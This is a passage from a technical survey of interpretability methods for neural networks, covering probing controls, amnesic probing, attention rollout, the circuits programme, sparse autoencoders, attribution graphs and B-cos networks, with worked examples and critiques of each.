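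The paper's best-known result is a rise in accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, but the test set had only 41 sentences, so the gain is about three more correct answers. The test also includes 369 nonsense variants, which replace the words around the subject and verb with random words of the same grammatical type. Accuracy on these rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent, or about 18 more correct answers, which is better evidence. The method needs the correct label for every sentence, so it is useful as an experiment but cannot repair a model that is processing new text.

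### What the probe learns by itself

Hupkes and colleagues had already warned that their own probes, if complex, may infer things that the network itself never computes. They thought a linear probe was reasonable for the hidden state, because the network's output layer also takes it as direct input. A probe for the gates might need to be more complex, because information in the gates reaches the output only after further multiplication and a non-linear step.

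*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, trained diagnostic classifiers with two hidden layers and reported that the model's state largely contained the information needed to choose the correct suffix, even when the model chose the wrong one. Such results are hard to interpret because a classifier with two hidden layers may have computed part of the answer that the model had not.

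Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They started from part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 labels in all. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with such labels, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

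| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can learn almost any labelling. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0) than on the real one (92.3). Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe is safer, but it still scored 71 per cent on random labels, which suggests that it also learns something by itself.

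The arithmetic experiment holds up fairly well against this criticism. Its classifiers were linear and had 15 inputs, and the running total depends on everything read so far, so a probe that memorised single symbols would not perform well. Hewitt and Liang themselves cite it as an example of careful task design.

A weakness of selectivity is that it may partly measure the layer being probed, not just the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. They suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which makes memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a similar problem. Its probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. It would therefore have ranked as the least selective of the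 probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. One answer is to identify the available shortcut and design the control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

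Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of whether probes should be simple. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. This is hard to fault as an argument about quantity of information, but if a network's state preserves the whole input, a strong enough probe can recover almost anything from it, including things the network has never computed. Voita and Titov proposed scoring a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy, and Belinkov thinks it more promising to study how hard a property is to extract than whether it is present.

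### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov says early probing work largely assumed that it does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property and observing the effect on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words.

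They first train an ordinary linear probe. They then delete from every activation the directions that the probe used, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Next, they pass the stripped activations to BERT's final step, which predicts the word. As a control, they also delete the same number of random directions, because any deletion may do damage. The table gives their results for text with no words hidden, where the input includes the word BERT has to predict and BERT gets about 94 per cent right.

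| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

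Broad part of speech is the clearest case of information that BERT uses. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Accuracy recovered fully when the researchers restored the labels and retrained the final step. By contrast, a probe easily finds phrase boundaries, but BERT predicted words marginally better without them.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. They removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, so little information of any kind remained. When they repeated the experiment with the target words hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67 per cent whether they removed the property or random directions, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

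In the hidden-word experiment, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly after all. Elazar and colleagues also point out that the network may use them at an earlier stage and no longer need them by the last layer.

Across six properties, they found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for predicting words. Such a small sample is weak evidence for a general claim, and the individual cases matter more.

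This conclusion is compatible with the Amsterdam one, although Belinkov contrasts them, because the two experiments changed different things. Giulianelli and colleagues pushed activations towards the right answer for a property that their test directly required, while Elazar and colleagues deleted properties that might or might not help to predict a word. Belinkov also cites some evidence in favour of probes from Lovering and colleagues, who found that the easier a property was to extract, the more consistent a model's predictions were with it.

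As Belinkov notes, a researcher has to choose the property before training the probe, so probing cannot find a variable that nobody thought to look for, however good the controls are. Researchers at the hub laboratories later used probes in large numbers despite this limitation.

### Attention rollout

The Amsterdam group also used methods other than classifiers. Hupkes's dissertation follows the agreement study with a chapter on switching off individual neurons and another on splitting an LSTM's computation into the contributions of particular words. Transformers were replacing LSTMs at the time, and they seemed easier to explain. In each layer, attention weights measure how much each word position draws on every other position, and many researchers simply plotted them.

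Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, explained why attention weights in the upper layers fail to show which words a model is using. Each position there already contains a mixture of many words, so a large weight on the position of "key" need not mean that the model is drawing on the word "key". The paper's attention rollout method traces the weights back to the input. It averages the attention heads in each layer and reserves half of the total for what the position already held, because a transformer layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. A weight of 0.6 therefore counts as 0.3. Rollout multiplies these numbers along every path from a word to the output, then adds the products. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each word to the output.

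They trained a six-layer transformer to predict a verb's number from phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". To find out which words mattered, they blanked out one word at a time and measured the change in the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these measurements, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the fourth layer, raw attention had almost no correlation with them (−0.09), while rollout reached 0.62 and flow 0.70.

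The improvement did not carry over well to a larger model. They compared the methods with input gradients on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Raw attention reached 0.09 in the last layer, rollout 0.13 and flow 0.14, all close to zero.

Rollout, like LRP, estimates which inputs mattered and does not test a proposed algorithm. Because attention weights are never negative, rollout also cannot show that a word counted against the answer, a defect it shares with LRP's positive-only rule. In one sentence about an "article" on large "systems", the model correctly chose the singular, but both rollout and flow gave high weights to both nouns.

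Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because their methods make many simplifying assumptions about how information moves through a transformer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical study, interprets rollout as a summary of how attention spreads information between inputs, not as an exact account of the hidden states.

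## The circuits and features programme, 2020 to 2026

Anyone who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this in *Zoom In* (2020) by proposing to study a network's individual neurons, and even individual weights, much as early biologists studied cells. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

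"Zoom In" makes three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, and that each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (often just one neuron). The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which the essay calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues described all three claims as speculative. They modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

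### A circuit in the weights

Their clearest example is a family of curve-detecting neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The layer below contains simpler curve detectors. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every place in the image, so the connection between a simpler detector and a later one is a 5 by 5 grid of weights.

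When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore activates when the simple detector detects a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. If the simple detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way suppresses the later neuron.

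Olah and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They generated images that strongly activate the neurons, and these contained curves. They also rotated photographs, and as one detector stopped responding, the next in the family took over. In the most demanding test, they set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. An LRP heatmap of one photograph can't be tested this way, because it doesn't predict how the network will respond to a different photograph.

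The account is still incomplete. Olah and colleagues did not know what the many smaller weights feeding into the curve detectors do. They also could not rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates the neurons.

They had much less evidence for universality. They found curve detectors in four well-known image networks but called this evidence anecdotal. It also concerns simple features rather than whole circuits. If universality is false, researchers have to start again with every new model, and they may only be able to study a few important ones.

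### The break with saliency maps

Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its history and quotes his explanation. Around 2018, interpretability in image research mostly meant saliency maps, heatmaps of the pixels that matter to a decision. Many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain distrusted them, for reasons like those in the critiques of LRP. Shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look.

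In June 2022, Olah explained in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* how reverse-engineering a network differs in substance from using saliency maps. He starts from the fact that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them out. Saliency maps avoid this problem by describing the network's behaviour near a single input. Someone who reverse-engineers a program avoids it by reading the code, a finite description of what the program does on every input. In Olah's analogy, a network's weights are the compiled program and its activations are the contents of memory.

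This aim is much more ambitious than explaining one decision. Olah expected, and accepted, that the work would be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program, with no standard procedure and no short answers.

Researchers have since broadened the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical meaning, which requires a claim about causes inside the network, from a broad one that covers any study of its internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would restrict the term to explanations that meet four conditions, including being causal and falsifiable. The curve circuit fits the narrow meaning well, since anyone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight.

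### Induction heads

Several members of the OpenAI team moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021. Elhage and colleagues began with the residual stream, to which every attention head and block of neurons adds its output. They then split the work of an attention head in two. The query-key (QK) part sets how much each position draws on each earlier position. The output-value (OV) part sets what information moves between them. If xⱼ is the stream at position *j*, the head adds the following to position *i*:

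Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × W_OV × xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W_OV is a fixed matrix. The attention weights depend on the text in a complicated way, but with those weights fixed, the rest is a weighted sum. In a transformer with only attention layers, researchers can therefore multiply the matrices along each route to describe directly how an input word affects the output.

This made it possible to explain a behaviour that involves two heads. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, a language model often predicts B. In an example from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model completes the name as follows.

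1. In an earlier layer, a head copies information about each word to the next position. The stream at "Sally" now records that the previous word was "Aunt".
2. At the end of the text, the current word is "Aunt". The QK part of a later head, called an induction head, gives a high attention weight to any position whose recorded previous word matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Sally".
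3. The OV part of the induction head copies "Sally" to the last position, which raises its logit.

The induction head could not do this alone, because without the earlier head the stream at "Sally" would contain nothing about "Aunt" to match. The mechanism also doesn't require the model to have seen the name in training, because it compares two places in the same text.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, other researchers had already described single heads with predictable behaviour, and the advance was explaining how two heads interact. They add that some researchers now want "mechanistic" to mean a complete causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads does not meet that standard because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeated pattern.

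### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues attempted a fuller account of how GPT-2 small, an openly available language model from OpenAI, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. The researchers measured success as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

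The circuit consists of several groups of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where it steers later heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, which doesn't require a general understanding of who gives and who receives.

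Some heads push against the correct answer, as do some neurons in the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b. When researchers switch off the name movers, backup heads take over part of their work, so an experiment that removed only the name movers would underestimate what they normally contribute.

To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the original logit difference remains. They can disable the other parts by setting activations to zero, replacing them with an average, or taking them from another sentence, and each method removes different information. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores change a great deal with such seemingly minor details. A high score is therefore evidence for a circuit under a particular test, so researchers have to report the test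 with the score.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

To write activation patching as a formula, call the input on which the model shows the behaviour clean and the other one corrupted. Let M be the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits, and let c be the activation of one component. The effect of patching the component is

M(corrupted input, with c set to its clean value) − M(corrupted input)

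This requires a separate run of the model for every component. Testing each neuron of pythia-1b once would take 131,072 runs for a single pair of sentences. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

(clean value of c − corrupted value of c) × ∂M/∂c

The gradient ∂M/∂c comes from the corrupted run. If the component has many activations, the products are added up.

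The small network that illustrated the LRP rules also shows where the estimate fails. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − 0.5a₂), and its output is h₁ + 2h₂. The clean input is (1, 2), which gives an output of 5, and the corrupted input is (0, 2), which gives an output of 2.

| Component | Clean value | Corrupted value | Patching effect | Attribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
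| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| h₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The estimate is exact for the hidden neurons because the output is linear in them. For a₁, it misses two thirds of the effect. In the corrupted run, the input to h₂ is −1, so its ReLU is off and the gradient through it is zero, even though restoring a₁ would switch the neuron on. Taking the gradient from the clean run instead gives an estimate of 5, which is also wrong.

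Attribution patching is therefore best for shortlisting candidates, which activation patching can then check. In using it, circuit researchers have also returned to gradient-based scores, the family of methods Olah had wanted to distance his work from.

### Superposition

The original plan was to identify circuits from individual neurons and their connections, but many neurons have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot consider separately.

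In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons, which would help explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things.

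This is possible because a layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Even two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, reading the activations along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. Each feature can therefore be recovered perfectly when it is the only one active. When two are active at strength 1, they interfere, and each reads as 0.5. Superposition thus suits features that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs in photographs.

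An approach that depends on understandable units has to undo superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described this as the focus of his team's research at the time. Superposition also exposed a problem with defining features. If a feature is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is a feature too, and a polysemantic neuron needs no explanation. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed, though he admitted this is fuzzier. He also suggested that features might be the things to which a network would ideally give a neuron each if it had enough neurons, but nobody can observe what such a network would do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the concept of a feature central yet elusive.

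### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover the separate features. It takes a model's activations x, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x̂ = W₂f

In the simplest version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second keeps most feature strengths at zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

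The penalty makes the autoencoder always underestimate the strength of features, a problem known as shrinkage that later designs try to correct. Suppose the activations contain one feature of strength a, and the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction. Its estimate f then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. The penalty can also lead features to absorb each other. If the dictionary has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, the feature for US cities may stop responding to those two, and the label "US cities" will then be wrong in the most common cases.

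Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 led to much further work, including a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Ameisen and colleagues also cite studies in which the method performed poorly on practical tasks such as classifying text and steering a model's behaviour. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, also raised doubts in a post titled *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Readable features can be useful without being the units in which the model computes, and a good reconstruction alone doesn't show that they are.

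### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

Sparse autoencoders decompose what a model represents at one point, but not the computation between points. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that combines features into circuits. They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's neurons with more readable features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a block of neurons will output from what the block receives. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from the stream in one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xₗ for the stream in layer *l*, the features are

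fₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

and the predicted output of the block in that layer is

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ f₁ + D₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ fₗ

The E and D matrices are learned, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the small model and 235 in Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the small model and about 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

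Cross-layer transcoders make the explanations shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it cannot show that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in the longer one, which may be a real part of the model's computation.

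Replacing the model's neurons with the transcoder and leaving the rest unchanged produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. The test set contained only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy predictions, but 50 per cent is still low for a model meant to stand in for another.

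Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a further version for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns, and the divisors each layer uses to normalise the stream, at the values the original model computed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but because the error terms correct every difference, the match is no evidence that the features are right.

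Freezing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The weight of the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

Aₛ→ₜ = fₛ × wₛ→ₜ

where fₛ is the strength of *s*, and wₛ→ₜ is the gradient of *t*'s input with respect to it, with the frozen parts held constant. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. This is the same kind of calculation as gradient times input, to which the basic LRP rule reduces in ReLU networks.

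Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, A² holds the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along three, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Typically this removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent. A person then groups related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods the team tried was good enough.

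### An addition, tested by perturbation

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another uses the numbers' rough sizes to reach a sum of about 92, and together the two paths favour 95.

The model needs the features for particular pairs, even though they look redundant. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature is active for both correct pairs, that total is positive, so it must also be active for at least one of the wrong pairs. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step.

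A graph describes the replacement model, so it only suggests what the original may be doing. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model, usually by reversing the sign of a whole group, and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path was disrupted, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with high confidence.

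The experiment supports the division into two paths better than it supports the exact arithmetic. If the model had added 9 to 9, then by the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such numbers.

In broader tests, they compared the graph's influence scores for pairs of features with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the original model and in the frozen replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects could become badly wrong.

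These tests are also somewhat generous. The researchers usually changed many features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns frozen during the perturbations, so the changes could not redirect the model's attention. The tests therefore leave out one of the main ways the graph might be wrong.

### What the graphs leave out

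Frozen attention is the most serious limit that Ameisen and colleagues report. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the interesting part, the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt". They concede that this could count as a step backwards from the earlier work on induction heads. The sentence about the keys and the cabinet would probably have the same problem. A graph could show that information about the plural moved from "keys" to the last position, but not why a head attended to "keys" instead of "cabinet".

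The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature for tokens following "(b)" led to the answer "B", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

Error terms cause a different problem because they feed into the graph, but nothing in the graph explains them. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware when the request was written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. This gap is worrying for safety uses of the method, since people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts.

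The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. Explaining why it invents a fact about someone may therefore require explaining why a "can't answer" feature stayed inactive. The researchers could find such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictitious Michael Batkin, but this requires a good guess about what to compare, a difficulty that Belinkov also described for probes.

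Names for features are unreliable too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them, so what looks like a feature for saying "during" is several narrower ones. When they checked arithmetic features against every possible two-digit sum, they found that they had mislabelled some after looking only at ordinary text. They had taken a feature for the pair 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. Such mistakes are probably more common for features like "harmful request", which can't be checked against a complete list of cases.

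An attribution graph also applies to only one prompt. The team would like to find connections that hold for every input, as the weights of the curve circuit do, but most of those they extracted were hard to understand. This is partly because of superposition, with millions of features sharing the same residual stream. Two features can be strongly connected in the weights but never be active together, so the connection has no effect. Weighting connections by how often the features occur together filters out many of these cases, but it also hides a feature whose function is to suppress another. The method came out of a rejection of saliency maps, but like them it mostly explains one input at a time, though in terms of internal steps instead of pixels.

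The computing required is a further obstacle outside the large laboratories. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100 AI processor would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features. They also said that using the model's ordinary neurons instead, with the rest of the method unchanged, can still give useful results. Yao and colleagues likewise needed no learned dictionary of features for the agreement circuit they published in 2026.

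## B-cos networks in Saarbrücken, 2021 to 2026

Circuit researchers study networks that are already trained, so they have to undo the superposition that training produced. The group at the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken instead trained a different kind of network. Its first attempt, the CoDA Nets of 2021, reduced to a single linear transformation for each input but did not fit easily into existing designs. Böhle and colleagues therefore built the B-cos unit to directly replace the ordinary units in standard image networks.

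### The unit

An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, which gives wᵀx. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to a length of 1, written ŵ. It then multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on how closely the input and the weights point the same way:

B-cos(x) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researcher chooses B. If B is 1, the extra factor equals 1 and the unit is linear.

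In a B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights of (1, 0), the input (5, 0) points the same way as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The input (3, 4) has the same length, but its cosine with the weights is 0.6. A linear unit would output 3 for this input, while the B-cos unit outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. An input of length 5 produces the maximum output of 5 only if it is perfectly aligned with the weights.

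### From many layers to one matrix

For any particular input, the cosine is a fixed number, so for the input (3, 4) the unit above gives the same output as a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). A neighbouring unit with weights (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 and outputs 3.2, so the layer outputs 1.8 and 3.2.

Suppose a final unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) takes these two values as input. The cosine between its weights and the values is about 0.99, and it outputs 3.61. Multiplying the two layers together gives weights of 0.357 and 0.635 on the original inputs, 3 and 4. The inputs therefore contribute 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to the output of 3.61.

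The same multiplication works for any number of layers, provided that none of them has biases, which would affect the output without being attributable to any input. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some small networks trained with biases, the biases accounted for most of the gap between the two leading answers. The group's convolutional networks have no biases.

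Like a B-cos network, a ReLU network without biases reduces exactly to one matrix for each input, and gradient times input, the equivalent of the basic LRP rule, recovers it. Böhle and colleagues accept this. Their only objection is that the matrices of ordinary networks are hard for people to read, and they use the cosine factor to make them readable.

Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still misrepresent an input's causal effect. For the single unit with weights (1, 0), the input (3, 4) has contributions of 1.8 and 0. But setting the second input to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the resulting input, (3, 0), is perfectly aligned with the weights. The second input therefore lowered the output by 1.2, even though its contribution is 0. This happens because the contributions divide up the output with the cosines held fixed, while the cosines depend on the input.

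### Why the weights come to resemble the input

A B-cos network can reach its maximum output only if every unit's weights are aligned with its input. The group trains its networks with binary cross-entropy, a loss function that rewards a large output for the correct class. Over many pictures of horses, training can most easily produce large outputs by turning the weights towards patterns that the pictures share. A larger B reduces the output of poorly aligned units more, so training pushes the weights harder towards alignment.

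A linear classifier's best weights, by contrast, describe the boundary between two classes, so they change when one class changes, even if the other stays the same. In a two-dimensional example, Böhle and colleagues kept one cluster of points fixed and moved the other. The linear weights turned a long way, but the B-cos weights with a large B pointed at the fixed cluster before and after the move.

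Kindermans and colleagues had shown that a linear model's weights may not point at the signal when the data also contain interference. They left the model unchanged and learned the signal separately. The Saarbrücken group responded by training the model so that its own weights show the signal.

The group also had to change how it encodes colour. Black is normally three zeros, and a contribution is a weight times an input value, so a black pixel could never contribute. B-cos networks receive each colour together with its opposite, so black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The weights on each pair also indicate a colour, so researchers can display a row of the matrix as a colour picture, which often looks like the object.

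Accurate explanations can still be hard to read. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks had learned to give every class a large positive contribution from the edges of the image, then use the object to subtract from the wrong classes. Since every image has edges, the networks had rebuilt a bias. The explanations accurately highlighted the edges, which made them of little use to a person. The group fixed the problem by changing the training targets so that training rewarded negative evidence less.

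### Accuracy and localisation

The first B-cos networks lost little accuracy. Böhle and colleagues compared four of them with ordinary versions on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG-11 gained 0.6 percentage points, and the other three lost between 1.1 and 1.9. Training and running the B-cos networks took up to 60 per cent longer, though the group expected better code to reduce the extra time.

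Later results varied more. Böhle and colleagues reported a loss of only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 under ordinary training, but 5.0 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent design with a carefully tuned training procedure. Among vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, the smallest lost 10.3 points and the largest 0.7. The group points out that its convolutional networks nearly always match or beat ordinary ones that also lack biases. This suggests that the loss in convolutional networks comes largely from removing the biases, but that removal is part of the method, so anyone who adopts it accepts the full loss.

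The group tests the explanations on a grid of nine photographs, each from a different class. For each class in turn, the test measures what share of the positive contributions to the network's score falls on the right photograph. An explanation that spread them evenly would score 11 per cent. On a B-cos DenseNet-121, the B-cos explanation scored 92 per cent. Integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, scored 51 per cent on the same network and 23 per cent on an ordinary DenseNet-121, so a good part of the improvement comes from the network.

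The grids contain only photographs that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, which makes the test easier than ordinary use. The test also rests on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies inside that class's photograph, so a faithful explanation scores lower when evidence comes from a neighbouring photograph. The test measures where the contributions fall, so it cannot detect the problem with the second input in the small example.

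Vision transformers scored between 70 and 87 per cent on grids of four, where an even spread would score 25. Attention rollout, the Amsterdam method, scored 25 because it produces the same map whichever class is being explained. The claim of exactness is weaker for these transformers because they add a learned position code to every patch, and part of the output comes from that code instead of the picture. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it as an open problem.

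### Converting networks that already exist

Training from scratch is a serious obstacle when a large model costs millions of dollars to train. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) tried to reuse the weights of ordinary networks. Much of the conversion leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, they adapt the first layer to six colour channels by giving half of each old weight to the colour and minus half to its complement. They also keep the ReLUs and leave the weights at their original lengths.

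Raising B from 1 to 2 and removing the biases are the only steps that change what the network computes. The researchers do both at once, then train the network further to recover its accuracy.

Their experiments on ResNet-18 separate the two effects. The linear summary of the ordinary network scored 21 per cent on the grid test. Removing only the biases, which made the summary exact, raised the score to 34 per cent. Raising only B, from 1 to 2, gave 47 per cent, and making both changes gave 88 per cent. An exact explanation was therefore not much better than an inexact one unless training also pushed the weights to align.

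| Network | Ordinary accuracy | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
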